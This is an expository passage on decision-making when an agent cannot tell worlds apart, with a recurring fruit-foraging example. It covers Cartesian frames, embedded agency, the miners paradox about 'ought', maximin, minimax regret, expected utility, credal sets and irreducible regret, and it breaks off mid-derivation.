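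### Not knowing what one has done

An agent can also carry out an action without knowing exactly what it did. Bacchus and colleagues describe a robot that moves along a line, and write advance(x, y) for an action in which it tries to move x units and actually moves y. The robot chooses x but doesn't control y. It can't tell advance(3.0, 3.2) from advance(3.0, 2.8), because it knows only that it tried to move 3.0 units. The option available to it is the command "move 3.0", which may produce any of a range of movements.

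An agent whose actions have inexact effects becomes less certain about the world each time it acts. If a robot knows its exact position and each move has an error of at most b units, it will know its position to within b after one move and to within 2b after two. A sensor can narrow the range again, but a robot that uses only error bounds makes poor use of the readings. Suppose a sensor is accurate to within 2 units, and many readings all fall between 2.8 and 3.1. From the bounds alone, the robot can conclude only that the true value is between 1.1 and 4.8, however many more readings fall in that range. Bacchus and colleagues therefore also give each possible movement and reading a likelihood. To update its beliefs, the robot multiplies the probability of each earlier situation by the likelihood of the movement or reading in that situation. The likelihoods can depend on the world. In one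 of their examples, the standard deviation of the robot's movement is 2.4 on a slippery surface and 0.5 elsewhere.

The expected utility of a command then averages over what the agent might end up doing as well as over the worlds:

EU(a | o) = the sum, over all worlds w and all results y, of P(w | o) × P(y | a, w) × u(w, y),

where u(w, y) is the utility of actually doing y in world w. Suppose a red fruit hangs beside a green one, and a forager that reaches for the red one grabs the green one by mistake one time in ten and swallows it without noticing. Reaching for the red fruit is then worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−14) = +2.2. This is the same as the value of eating a fruit that looks red at dusk, since in both cases the forager ends up with a green fruit one time in ten. But a second look makes the forager safer at dusk and does nothing for a clumsy hand.

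We can also treat the slip as part of the world, as we did with errors of the eye. Each world then splits into one in which the hand will slip and one in which it won't. The forager can't tell these apart when it chooses, so it has to give the same command in both.

### Perception defined through action

The models so far specify what an agent perceives separately from what it can do. Scott Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames, first published in 2020, has no perception map and defines what an agent observes in terms of its options. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame as a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that assigns an outcome a · e to each pair of options a in A and e in E. The paper usually calls this outcome a possible world, but it includes what the agent does, so the forager's "worlds"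 correspond to the environment's options.

Here is a frame for the forager that leaves out ripeness to keep the matrix small.

| | Fruit is red | Fruit is green |
|---|---|---|
| always eat | red, eaten | green, eaten |
| always leave | red, left | green, left |
| eat if red | red, eaten | green, left |
| eat if green | red, left | green, eaten |

A blindfolded forager has only the top two rows. Better perception therefore adds options to a frame, just as new actions do. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a driver choosing between a seaside road and a highway. She values the seaside road at 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sunshine, and the highway at 5 in any weather. If she discovers a country road that she values at 6 in any weather, her frame gains a row. If she instead learns the weather before setting out, her frame gains rows such as "seaside if sunny, otherwise highway", which has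 a value of 5 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sunshine.

Rohin Shah summarises Garrabrant's definition of observation in the *Alignment Newsletter*. An agent observes a property S if, for any two of its options a and b, it also has the option "a if S, otherwise b". More exactly, if we treat S as a set of outcomes, the agent needs an option c such that, for every e in E,

c · e = a · e if c · e is in S, and c · e = b · e if c · e is not in S.

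The forager with all four rows observes whether the fruit is red. For example, it can combine "always eat" and "always leave" into "eat if red". The blindfolded forager can't, so it doesn't observe colour. Neither forager would observe ripeness if we put it back into the frame, because neither has the option "eat if ripe". If an agent has at least two actions with different outcomes in every world, and can assign any action to any cell, the facts it observes about the world are exactly the unions of its cells, so Garrabrant's definition agrees with the perception map.

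For other agents, Garrabrant's definition can give odd results. Suppose a forager sees colour perfectly, but a reflex prevents it from following "eat if green", leaving it with the other three options. It doesn't count as observing colour, even if it eats red fruit and leaves green fruit every day, because, as Shah notes, an agent must have *every* conditional policy on a property to observe it. A forager that can only leave fruit, however, counts as observing toxicity and every other property, because its one option is the same as "leave if toxic, otherwise leave". Ay and Löhr's passive observer, by contrast, perceives only what its sensors can distinguish. Garrabrant's definition is therefore a better guide to which information an agent can use than to which information reaches it.

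### Nothing is both observed and controlled

Cartesian frames also give a definition of control. Whatever the environment does, an agent can *ensure* a property if one of its options always produces it, and *prevent* the property if one of its options always avoids it. It *controls* a property if it can do both. The forager controls whether it eats the fruit. It can prevent itself from eating toxic fruit by leaving everything, but it can't ensure that it eats a ripe one. Seeing colour also gives it control over whether its action matches the colour, where a match means eating red fruit and leaving green fruit. It can ensure a match with "eat if red" and prevent one with "eat if green", while a blindfolded forager can do neither.

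These definitions ignore probabilities. If we add one environment option in which lightning kills the forager before it reaches the fruit, the forager can no longer ensure that it eats, and so no longer controls whether it eats, however rare lightning is. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) extends control to frames with several agents and adds a looser notion, manageability. An agent can manage a property if it can ensure the property provided that the other agents behave in particular ways with a given degree of certainty.

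The definitions imply that no agent can both observe and control the same property if the environment has at least one option. An agent that controls S has an option "yes" that always produces S and an option "no" that never does. If it also observes S, it must have the option "no if S, otherwise yes". When the agent takes this option, the environment can take any of its own. If the outcome is in S, it is the same outcome "no" would have produced, which is never in S. If the outcome is not in S, it is the same outcome "yes" would have produced, which is always in S. Both cases are contradictory, so the agent can't have this option. If the environment has no options, no contradiction arises, because there are no outcomes and any claim about all of them is trivially true.

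Shah points out that even a little influence over S rules out observing it. A similar contradiction arises if the agent's choice affects whether S holds in just one environment option. The environment must therefore completely determine any property the agent observes. This condition isn't sufficient, because the environment also completely determines colour, and the blindfolded forager doesn't observe it.

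This result is consistent with a forager seeing a fruit on a branch and then knocking it off, because the forager observes whether the fruit is there now and controls whether it will be there in a minute. A frame has no built-in notion of time. One frame can cover a whole sequence of choices if its options are policies and its outcomes are histories, but we need a series of frames to represent the passage of time. In Shah's example, Alice moves first in a game of chess. In the frame for her whole game, she doesn't observe Bob's first move, because her own first move can't depend on it. If we count her first move as part of the environment, she does observe Bob's move in the frame for the rest of her game. She controls less and observes more as the game goes on.

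### Agents inside their world

All these models put a fixed boundary between the agent and the world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that real agents have no such boundary. They compare Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to change. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function that turns button presses into pictures. Emmy has no such function, because her action is just another fact about the world.

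This makes it hard to say which actions are available to Emmy. She will perform only one of them, but she has to work out what would have happened if she had performed the others. In a decision matrix, the modeller has already filled in every row, whereas Emmy has to fill them in by reasoning about a world that includes herself. If she knows herself well enough to be certain that she won't perform an action, its probability is zero, and the probability of any result given that action is 0/0, which is undefined.

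Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that makes a worse mistake. It has to choose between $5 and $10, and it has access to its own source code. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One such statement is "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If this had a proof, the program would find it and take the $5, which would make the first half of the statement true. The second half would also be true, because in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, and the program would not take the $10. The program can therefore prove that if the statement has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. Given enough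 time, the program finds the proof and takes the $5.

Emmy's boundary can also be ambiguous. If two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, she might control one or both, depending on what we count as Emmy. None of this matters for the forager, whose skin is a good boundary as long as nothing copies or predicts it and it doesn't need to reason about its own choice. The problem is serious for agents that know their own workings or meet copies of themselves, because a decision matrix assumes what such an agent has to work out.

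Cartesian frames deal with part of this problem. They allow many boundaries in the same world, so one frame can treat a sports team as the agent while another treats one player as the agent and the teammates as part of the environment. Shah writes a frame in which the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight. He doesn't think anyone should model the atmosphere as an agent, but he uses this odd example to make readers think about the underlying rule. Every frame still assumes that its agent can choose freely, so, as Shah notes, frames can't be applied directly to deterministic physical laws.

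In *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, Biehl and Polani (2017) start from such laws and try to find actions and perceptions within them. One of their examples is the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. A *glider* is a small shape that travels across the grid. Biehl and Polani treat an entity as a pattern that specifies the states of certain squares at certain moments, so a glider's whole path is one pattern. That pattern already includes everything the glider does, so the glider can't do anything else, and they have to look for alternatives in other possible histories.

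Under one definition, an entity acts at time t if an entity in another history could occupy the same squares at t, in exactly the same surroundings, and be different at t + 1. The surroundings then don't determine what the entity does next, so no observer in those surroundings could predict it. The corresponding definition of perception takes all the entities that share the same past up to t and groups together the surroundings that give the same probabilities for what the entity will be like at t + 1. Each group is a perception. For the groups to be well defined, two entities with the same past must never go on to differ within a single history.

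The definitions agree with the usual ones when the boundary is already known. If the agent is a memory that interacts with an environment, two states of the environment give the same percept when they have the same effect on the memory's next state, whatever the memory contains now. For a forager that remembers only colour, red-ripe and red-toxic have the same effect, so its two cells follow from the dynamics and need not be assumed. The memory can act exactly when the state of the environment leaves some uncertainty about the memory's next state. Biehl and Polani's definition also allows an entity to act by changing its own extent, which a fixed boundary excludes, because two entities may differ in which squares they occupy at t + 1.

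These are weak notions of action and availability. An entity's alternative is what a different entity would have done in its place, which doesn't establish that the entity itself could have chosen otherwise. Purely random events also satisfy the definition of an action. Biehl and Polani accept this and rely on a sensible choice of entities, or a future definition of goals, to exclude such events. They don't derive the set of entities from the dynamics alone, so someone has to supply a criterion for which patterns count as entities. Without one, the definitions don't pick out any perceptions or actions.

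## What "best action" means when worlds look the same

The forager does best to eat a red fruit if it is ripe and leave it if it is toxic. Both worlds are in the same cell, so the forager has to take the same action in both, and "the best action" can mean several things.

### Five definitions

Let o be the percept, c the cell of worlds that yield it, and w the actual world. An action a can be best in any of these senses:

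- It is best in the actual world if u(w, a) ≥ u(w, b) for every action b.
- It is best in every world of the cell if u(v, a) ≥ u(v, b) for every action b and every world v in c.
- It has the best worst case if no other action has a higher minimum utility over the worlds in c. The rule of choosing such an action is *maximin*.
- It has the smallest worst regret if no other action has a lower maximum regret over the worlds in c. The regret of a in v is the utility the agent misses there: r(v, a) = (the highest utility that any action has in v) − u(v, a). This rule is *minimax regret*.
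- It has the highest expected utility given the cell if EU(a | o) ≥ EU(b | o) for every action b.

When the forager can only eat a red fruit or leave it, neither action is best in both worlds. Eating has the higher expected utility, +4. But leaving is best under maximin, because eating can yield −20. Leaving is also best under minimax regret, because its maximum regret is 10, compared with 20 for eating.

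Now suppose the forager can also nibble the fruit and walk away, which has a utility of +6 if the fruit is ripe and −2 if it is toxic.

| Action | Ripe (0.8) | Toxic (0.2) | Worst utility | Worst regret | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eat | +10 | −20 | −20 | 20 | +4 |
| nibble | +6 | −2 | −2 | 4 | +4.4 |
| leave | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Nibbling has the highest expected utility and the smallest worst-case regret, even though it is not the best action in either world. Under maximin, the forager still leaves the fruit, because the worst payoff from nibbling is −2 and the worst from leaving is 0. A forager that guessed which world it was in and then took the best action for that world would never nibble.

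If q is the probability that the fruit is ripe, nibbling has an expected utility of 8q − 2 and eating has one of 30q − 20. Nibbling is the best action when q is between 1/4 and 9/11 (about 0.82), so it suits a forager that is unsure. Below that range the forager should leave the fruit, and above it the forager should eat it. A green fruit is ripe with probability 0.2, so nibbling it has an expected utility of −0.4 and the forager should still leave it.

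### The miners

Philosophers discuss the same structure in a story about a flooded mine. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, take it from Derek Parfit, who credited Donald Regan. Ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. They have enough sandbags to block one shaft, but blocking it sends all the water into the other and drowns anyone inside. If they block neither, both shafts fill halfway and only the lowest miner drowns.

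| Action | Saved if miners are in A | Saved if miners are in B |
|---|---|---|
| block A | 10 | 0 |
| block B | 0 | 10 |
| block neither | 9 | 9 |

Kolodny and MacFarlane find it natural for the rescuers to accept each of the first four statements below, and the fifth seems to follow from (2), (3) and (4).

(1) We ought to block neither shaft.

(2) If the miners are in A, we ought to block A.

(3) If they are in B, we ought to block B.

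(4) The miners are in one shaft or the other.

(5) Either we ought to block A or we ought to block B.

But (5) contradicts (1). The forager has the same problem. It ought to nibble the red fruit, even though the fruit must be either ripe or toxic, and the forager ought to eat it if it is ripe and leave it if it is toxic.

Blocking neither shaft has the best worst case and the smallest maximum regret. It also has the highest expected number of survivors unless the rescuers are more than 90 percent sure of one shaft. The case therefore can't be used to choose between maximin, minimax regret and expected utility, but all three conflict here with the view that the agent ought to do whatever is best in the actual world.

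### Whether "ought" follows the facts

Objectivists defend that view. They hold that people ought to do what is best in light of all the facts, known and unknown, so they reject (1). The obvious objection is that the rescuers can't use such an "ought", because they don't have all the facts. The philosopher G. E. Moore replied that we can be justified in saying that we ought to do something if it is probably best. But the rescuers should block neither shaft, even though they are certain that this is not best. Kolodny and MacFarlane give another counterexample, in which a driver speeds through a blind country crossing. There is very probably no car coming, so speeding is very probably best in light of all the facts, but nobody would tell the driver to do it.

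They cite Allan Gibbard's diagnosis that objective "oughts" give only the order of the actions in each world. A choice under uncertainty also depends on how far apart the actions' utilities are. For example, suppose nibbling a toxic fruit had a utility of −15 instead of −2. The order of the three actions would not change in either world, but the expected utility of nibbling would fall to +1.8, and the forager should eat instead.

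Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, argues that objectivism can push people towards terrible choices. In his example, taken from Frank Jackson, Jill is a doctor treating a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but she can't tell which is which. Jill knows that A isn't the best drug in light of all the facts. If she is an objectivist, and rational people intend to do what they believe they ought to do, she must intend not to give A. She would then be taking a 50 percent chance of killing her patient to cure a minor complaint.

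Objectivists usually answer by separating wrongness from blame. In *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, Graham gives the example of Chen, who flips a light switch to help someone find a wallet. Against all her evidence, the switch sets off a bomb that kills twenty people. For an objectivist, Chen acts wrongly but blamelessly, like someone who takes another person's coat from a cloakroom because it looks exactly like their own. She would even deserve blame for *not* flipping the switch. Graham also complains, fairly, that critics who say a moral theory must guide action rarely explain what this means. But Jill's case is harder for an objectivist than Chen's, because Jill knows that drug A is not the objectively best choice and should give it anyway.

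### Whether "ought" follows the agent's information

On the opposite view, which some philosophers call subjectivism and others perspectivism, what people ought to do depends on their beliefs or evidence. Then (1) is true, and (2) and (3) are false as they stand, although if the rescuers *know* that the miners are in shaft A, they ought to block shaft A. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that (2) and (3) seem perfectly acceptable to anyone who is deliberating, and that the view makes advice hard to understand. Suppose someone who knows where the miners are tells the rescuers, "No, you ought to block shaft A." This adviser seems to disagree with them and to be right, but is obviously not making a claim about what their present evidence supports.

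*The Case of the Miners* (Andrić 2013) answers the objection about (2) and (3). Andrić thinks they sound true because we hear them as claims about what would be the best thing to happen. It would be best if the rescuers blocked the right shaft, but it doesn't follow that they ought to try. Suppose they block shaft A on a guess and save everyone. Even after learning where the miners were, they should admit that they took an irresponsible risk. Andrić contrasts this with Oedipus, who thought it was fine to kill a stranger and marry a queen, but judged that he had acted wrongly once he learned who they were. Andrić concedes that Oedipus seems to be a counterexample to subjectivism in general, and defends subjectivism only for the miners.

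Kiesewetter answers the problem of advice by arguing that what you ought to do at a given time depends on the evidence available to you *at that time*. The adviser's statement is true because the rescuers will have heard it before they act. If the adviser is out of earshot, or the rescuers have good reason to distrust what they hear, they ought to block neither shaft. If they distrust the adviser for no good reason, they are ignoring evidence they have, and ought to block shaft A.

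Kiesewetter's view implies that a bystander who knows everything but refuses to share it could truly tell Jill that she ought to give drug A. He accepts this awkward result, but says that the remark is misleading because it suggests that the speaker has no better information to offer. His view fits the formal model well, since advice is one more percept and the agent should choose according to the cell it is in when it acts.

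### Two senses of "ought", or a different logic

Perhaps each side is right about a different sense of "ought". (1) would then use a subjective sense and (5) an objective one, and they wouldn't conflict. Kolodny and MacFarlane reply that two senses aren't enough. They imagine an adviser who doesn't know where the miners are but understands the water. He knows that if the rescuers block neither shaft, a wall will collapse, saving all ten miners if they are in A and drowning them all if they are in B. Blocking B would save them all if they are in B and drown them all if they are in A, and blocking A would lose one miner wherever they are. He should tell the rescuers to block A. But this isn't best in light of all the facts, and the rescuers' own evidence doesn't favor it, so his "ought" would need a third sense, and other advisers would need further ones.

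We could instead treat "ought" as a single word that depends on the evidence that is relevant in the context. To make sense of advice, that evidence would have to include what any possible adviser knows, even physicists working in the next shaft who hear the miners. The rescuers would then not know what they ought to do.

Kolodny and MacFarlane conclude that standard logic is at fault. From (1) and (2) alone, it lets us infer that the miners are not in shaft A, since otherwise we ought to block it. But we can't learn where the miners are from what we ought to do. Both this argument and the original one depend on *modus ponens*, the rule that takes us from "if X, then Y" and "X" to "Y", so Kolodny and MacFarlane reject the rule for sentences of this kind.

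Their account evaluates every "ought" relative to an information state, the set of worlds that might be actual given what is known. Whether a world in this set is ideal depends on the whole set. A world in which the miners are in shaft A and the rescuers block neither shaft is ideal while both locations are possible, but not once the information rules out shaft B. The "if" in (2) in effect adds the miners' location to the information, so (2) can be true while (1) is true relative to the information the rescuers actually have.

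Schwarz suggests ranking worlds by the expected value, given some information, of what the agent does in each world. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, every world in which the rescuers block a shaft gets a value of 5, and every world in which they block neither gets 9. This amounts to building expected utility into the meaning of "ought".

Other philosophers accept that "ought" depends on information but want to keep *modus ponens*. Willer argues in *A Remark on Iffy Oughts* that a good solution to the paradox doesn't require giving it up, and Charlow argues in *What we know and what to do* (2013) that rejecting it misses the real puzzle. In *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Dominance Reasoning*, Charlow also reports fairly broad agreement that the right notion of logical consequence avoids the challenge to *modus ponens*. On one such notion, an argument is valid if any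 information that supports the premises also supports the conclusion. Information that the miners are in shaft A, together with (2), supports blocking shaft A. But information that they are in either A or B supports neither location, so the rescuers can't reason from each location separately. The dispute continues, and Caso (2026), in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, still starts from Kolodny and MacFarlane's demands that "ought" be relative to information and that *modus ponens* fail.

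Muñoz and Spencer, in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, raise another problem for the view that the objective "ought" has more authority. The rescuers don't know which shaft they objectively ought to block, but they seem to know that they objectively ought to block *a* shaft, since blocking A and blocking B are both ways to do that. Blocking a shaft still isn't what they should do, so even a known objective "ought" can be bad guidance. *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020) rejects the step from "block A" to "block a shaft", replying that whether you ought to do something depends on how you would actually do it, and rescuers who set out to block a shaft might well block the wrong one. The puzzle doesn't arise in the formal model, because "block a shaft" isn't an element of the action set. It covers two actions, and its expected utility is undefined until we know how likely each one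 is.

### Knowing that something would work and knowing what would work

The rescuers know that some available action would save all ten miners. There is no action, however, of which they know that it would. Logicians who study ability have made this difference precise. Wang (2016), in *Beyond knowing that*, contrasts two formulas, where K means "the agent knows that" and φ(x) means that strategy x achieves the goal:

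K∃x φ(x): the agent knows that there is a strategy that works.

∃x K φ(x): there is a strategy that the agent knows to work.

*Epistemic Skills* (2025) traces the underlying distinction to the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951, and links the first formula to knowing *that* and the second to knowing *how*. *Inquisitive Logic as an Epistemic Logic of Knowing How* (2022) proves in its own system that knowing *how* implies knowing *that*, but the converse can fail.

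Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, illustrate the failure with two roads. In state u the left road leads to prosperity, and in state v the right road does. An agent that can't tell u from v has a successful strategy in each state but doesn't know how to reach prosperity, because the strategies differ. If the left road instead led to the same place from both states, the agent would know how to get there. According to *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings* (2019), several competing logics of know-how require that one strategy work in every indistinguishable state.

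Kolodny and MacFarlane consider using a similar idea to explain why it's false that the rescuers ought to save all ten. An outcome would be "choosable" only if the agents could knowingly do something that, given their information, was certain to produce it. Saving all ten isn't choosable for the rescuers, but it is for someone who knows where the miners are.

The order of the two quantifiers also matters for utilities. An outcome counts as a success if its utility is at least t. The highest t for which the agent knows that some action would succeed is the minimum, over worlds, of the best utility available in each. The highest t for which the agent knows how to succeed is the maximum, over actions, of each action's worst utility. For the rescuers, these values are 10 and 9. The second value can never exceed the first, because an action's worst utility is no higher than its utility in any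 world, which is no higher than the best utility available there.

Maximin also maximises the second number, so an agent that follows it secures the best result it knows how to guarantee. Know-how in this sense has the same weakness as maximin. If a treatment works for 999 patients in 1,000 and the doctor can't identify the exception, the doctor doesn't count as knowing how to cure any of them.

### For and against each rule

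Often no action is best in every world of the cell. When there is one, choosing it seems clearly right, but this rule assumes that the choice doesn't affect which world is actual. For example, someone might conclude that they should smoke because smoking is more pleasant whether or not they are going to get cancer. This wrongly treats the cancer as settled in advance. Charlow uses similar reasoning in a new argument against *modus ponens*, which he introduces with the line "If modus ponens is valid, you should take up smoking." The forager can use the rule safely because its actions don't affect whether a fruit is ripe or toxic.

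Maximin needs no probabilities, only a ranking of outcomes from worst to best. It is a sensible rule against an opponent who sees your choice and then picks the world that is worst for you, but whether a fruit is toxic doesn't depend on the forager's choice. A maximin forager would leave a red fruit even if only one in a million were toxic and a ripe one were worth +1,000. Seeing the fruit's colour wouldn't change the forager's decision, since both colours can be toxic.

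Simeone describes a less extreme form of caution. An agent sets a risk level α and compares actions by their *value-at-risk*, the highest utility that each reaches with probability at least 1 − α. He proves that this is the same as applying maximin to a well-chosen set of worlds whose total probability is at least 1 − α. If α is 0.1, the forager can't exclude the toxic world, which has probability 0.2, so it leaves the red fruit. If α is 0.2, it can exclude that world, so it eats. It never nibbles, and once it has excluded the toxic world, it makes the same choice whether eating a toxic fruit is worth −20 or −20,000.

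Minimax regret also works without probabilities, and it counts missed gains as well as losses. But adding an action that the agent won't choose can change which of the others it prefers. Suppose the forager can also make arrow poison from the fruit, with a utility of +9 if the fruit is toxic and −5 if it is ripe. The best result in the toxic world is now +9, so the worst regret for nibbling rises from 4 to 11. The worst regret for leaving is still 10, and for making poison it is 15. The forager now leaves the fruit instead of nibbling it, though it's hard to see why an option it rejects should matter. Neither maximin nor expected utility has this problem.

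Expected utility weights every outcome by its probability, so it avoids the excessive caution that comes from considering only the worst outcome, as maximin does. Unlike maximin, it requires the agent to have probabilities, and utilities that measure how much better one outcome is than another. Some philosophers also think that a rational agent may give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would give them, which is one reason others have tried to derive expected utility from axioms about preference.

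Small errors in the probabilities often reduce expected utility only slightly. A forager that thinks a red fruit is ripe with probability 0.83 will eat it when it should nibble, and loses 0.4 units of utility on average. But if it gives a green fruit the same probability of being ripe, it will eat that fruit when it should leave it, and loses 14 units on average.

Simeone considers an agent that relies on a predictor. The predictor is *calibrated* if its probabilities match the frequencies, so that 80 percent of the fruits it gives an 80 percent chance of being ripe are ripe. A calibrated predictor needn't be informative. One that gives every fruit a probability of 0.5 is calibrated, because half of all fruits are ripe. A forager that relies on it nibbles everything, expects +2 per fruit and gets +2 on average. A forager that also uses colour can get +2.2.

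### Why choosing cell by cell is enough

The figure of +2.2 comes from nibbling red fruit and leaving green fruit, which are the best actions in their own cells. One might worry that the best actions for separate cells don't add up to the best policy. Under expected utility they do, and the proof is short. The expected utility of a policy π is a sum over worlds, weighted by the prior, so we can group its terms by percept. In every world that yields percept o, the agent takes the same action, π(o), and P(w) equals P(o) × P(w | o). The cell therefore contributes P(o) × EU(π(o) | o), and

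EU(π) = the sum, over all percepts o, of P(o) × EU(π(o) | o).

The choice of π(o) affects only the term for o. Let a*(o) be an action with the highest expected utility given o. Since P(o) is never negative, choosing a*(o) makes that term as large as possible, and doing so for every percept makes the total as large as possible. If a policy chooses a worse action for some percept of positive probability, replacing that action with a*(o) raises the total. Lotteries over actions don't help, because a lottery's expected utility is a weighted average of the actions' expected utilities and can't exceed the highest. If the senses are noisy, we weight each pair of world and percept by P(w) × P(o | w) and group the pairs by percept in the same way.

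This makes the search much easier. With three actions and two colours, the forager compares six expected utilities instead of nine policies, and with twenty shades it compares 60 instead of about 3.5 billion.

The proof assumes that the agent can combine any action for one percept with any action for another. A forager that can learn only one habit for all fruit should nibble everything, for a total of +2, even though leaving is better for green fruit. The proof also assumes that the policy doesn't change the probabilities of worlds or percepts. If a rival learns that the forager trusts red fruit and starts painting toxic fruit red, the policy's value changes. Finally, the proof assumes that the utility of an action in a world doesn't depend on what the agent would have done after a different percept.

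Each world must also belong to exactly one cell and involve exactly one choice. Geanakoplos's gambler with the dial breaks this condition because the sets of states the gambler considers possible overlap. The absent-minded driver breaks it by passing two identical-looking junctions on one journey. Each cell must also have a best action, which is always true if the action set is finite. Finally, the agent must have a single prior.

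### When the agent has only a set of priors

A forager that has tasted ten red fruits and found eight of them ripe has little reason to think the true proportion is exactly 0.8. Simeone suggests that an agent with limited data can use a *credal set*, which contains every probability distribution that remains plausible. A cautious agent then finds the lowest expected utility that each action has under any distribution in the set, and chooses the action for which this is highest:

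choose a to maximise the lowest value of EU(a | o) over all distributions in the set.

| Probability that a red fruit is ripe | Lowest EU of eating | Lowest EU of nibbling | EU of leaving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 to 0.9 | +5.5 | +4.8 | 0 | eat |
| exactly 0.8 | +4 | +4.4 | 0 | nibble |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | −2 | +2.8 | 0 | nibble |
| 0.2 to 0.9 | −14 | −0.4 | 0 | leave |
| 0 to 1 | −20 | −2 | 0 | leave |

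If the set contains one distribution, the rule is ordinary expected utility, and if it contains all of them, the rule is maximin. Between these extremes, the forager becomes more cautious as it knows less, which seems reasonable. But each action is evaluated only under the distribution in the set that is worst for it, so adding one rather far-fetched distribution can change the choice. Someone also has to decide which distributions to include, which can be as hard as choosing a single prior.

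Under this rule, choosing the best action in each cell may not produce the best policy. Suppose the forager enters a new forest and doesn't know which of two priors is right. One is the original, in which 80 percent of red fruits and 20 percent of green fruits are ripe. The other swaps these percentages. Whichever colour the forager sees, the probability that the fruit is ripe could be 0.2 or 0.8. Nibbling could therefore have an expected utility as low as −0.4, so a forager choosing cell by cell leaves every fruit and gets 0.

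But half of all fruits are ripe under both priors, so nibbling everything has an expected utility of +2 under either one, and the forager should prefer that policy before looking. Once it sees any colour, it wants to abandon the policy. The forager would do better without seeing the colour, even though its cells form a proper partition and it updates both priors correctly. The proof fails because the prior that makes nibbling look bad for red fruit makes it look good for green fruit. No single prior gives both of the lowest values, so adding them produces a total that is too pessimistic.

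We can make the forager's choices consistent again by adding priors until every plausible proportion of red fruit that is ripe is paired with every plausible proportion for green fruit. The set then includes a forest where only 20 percent of fruits of either colour are ripe. In that forest, nibbling everything is worth −0.4, so the forager prefers to leave everything both before and after it looks. However, it must now consider possible a forest that it may have good reason to rule out.

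## What it costs not to tell worlds apart

A forager that can only eat a fruit or leave it gets +2 per fruit on average by eating the red ones, and no other policy that uses colour alone does better. If the forager could tell which fruits were toxic, it would eat every ripe fruit and leave the rest, for an average of +5. It therefore loses an average of 3 per fruit because it sees only colour. Practice can't reduce this loss, because the forager already follows the best policy based on colour.

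### Full-information value and irreducible regret

Write M(w) for the highest utility that any action has in world w. The *full-information value* is what an agent would average if it could choose the best action separately in every world:

V(full) = the sum, over all worlds w, of P(w) × M(w).

For the forager, M is 10 in the two ripe worlds and 0 in the two toxic ones, so V(full) = 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 5. The *irreducible regret* is the gap between V(full) and the highest expected utility of any policy based on the percepts. It is 3 for the forager that sees colour. A blindfolded forager's best policy is to leave everything, which has an expected utility of 0, so its irreducible regret is 5.

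We can also calculate the regret for each percept o:

D(o) = (the sum, over all worlds w, of P(w | o) × M(w)) − (the highest EU(a | o) of any action a).

When the fruit is red, an agent with full information would get 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average and eating brings 4, so the regret is 4. When it is green, an agent with full information would get 2 on average and leaving the fruit brings 0, so the regret is 2. Half of all fruits are red, so the average regret is 3.

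D(o) is also the lowest average regret that any action achieves in the cell. Eating a red fruit has a regret of 20 if it is toxic, for an average of 4. Leaving it has a regret of 10 if it is ripe, for an average of 8, so D(o) is 4. M(w) doesn't depend on the agent's action, so the action with the highest expected utility always has the lowest average regret, even when a different action is best by minimax regret.

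Meng and colleagues split an agent's total shortfall into irreducible regret, which comes from being unable to tell worlds apart, and excess regret, which comes from the agent's own errors. A forager that eats everything scores −5, which is 10 below the full-information value. Of that shortfall, 3 is irreducible and 7 is excess, and better learning can remove only the excess.

New senses can reduce irreducible regret, and so can new actions. If the forager can nibble, its best policy scores 2.2 and its regret falls from 3 to 2.8. But a new action can also raise both an agent's score and its regret. Suppose the forager can also make arrow poison, worth +9 from a toxic fruit and −5 from a ripe one. It should then nibble red fruit and make poison from green fruit, for a score of 5.3. The full-information value rises to 9.5, so the regret is now 4.2. Irreducible regret therefore measures what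 the agent could gain from better senses, and is a poor guide to how well it is doing.

### When ambiguity costs nothing

A forager that can smell toxicity but can't see colour can't tell the red-ripe world from the green-ripe one, because they smell the same. Its irreducible regret is still zero, because eating is best in both. Meng and colleagues, in their unreviewed preprint, prove that, in general, D(o) is zero exactly when one action is best in almost every world of the cell, meaning that any exceptions have a total probability of zero.

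The proof relies on regret never being negative. An action's average regret is therefore zero only if it has no regret, and so is a best action, in every world apart from those exceptions. With finitely many actions, some action reaches the lowest average, so D(o) is zero exactly when such an action exists. It needn't be the only best action in any of the worlds.

When worlds in the same cell demand different actions, the preprint gives a minimum for the loss. Suppose a cell contains two groups of worlds, with probabilities p₁ and p₂ given the percept. In group 1, action a₁ beats every other action by at least g₁. In group 2, a different action a₂ beats every other action by at least g₂. Whatever the agent does, it fails to take the best action throughout at least one group, so

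D(o) ≥ the smaller of p₁ × g₁ and p₂ × g₂.

A lottery doesn't help here either. For a red fruit, the two products are 0.8 × 10 = 8 and 0.2 × 20 = 4, so the bound is 4, which equals the regret. If the forager can also nibble, eating beats the next best action by only 4 in the ripe world, and leaving beats it by only 2 in the toxic world. The bound drops to 0.4, but the true regret is 3.6, because nibbling loses a little in both worlds and the bound includes only the smaller loss.

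With just two actions there is an exact formula. Let d(w) be the utility of eating minus the utility of leaving in world w. The larger of any two numbers x and y is (x + y + |x − y|) / 2. If we apply this to the utilities in each world, and then to the two expected utilities, the sums cancel and leave

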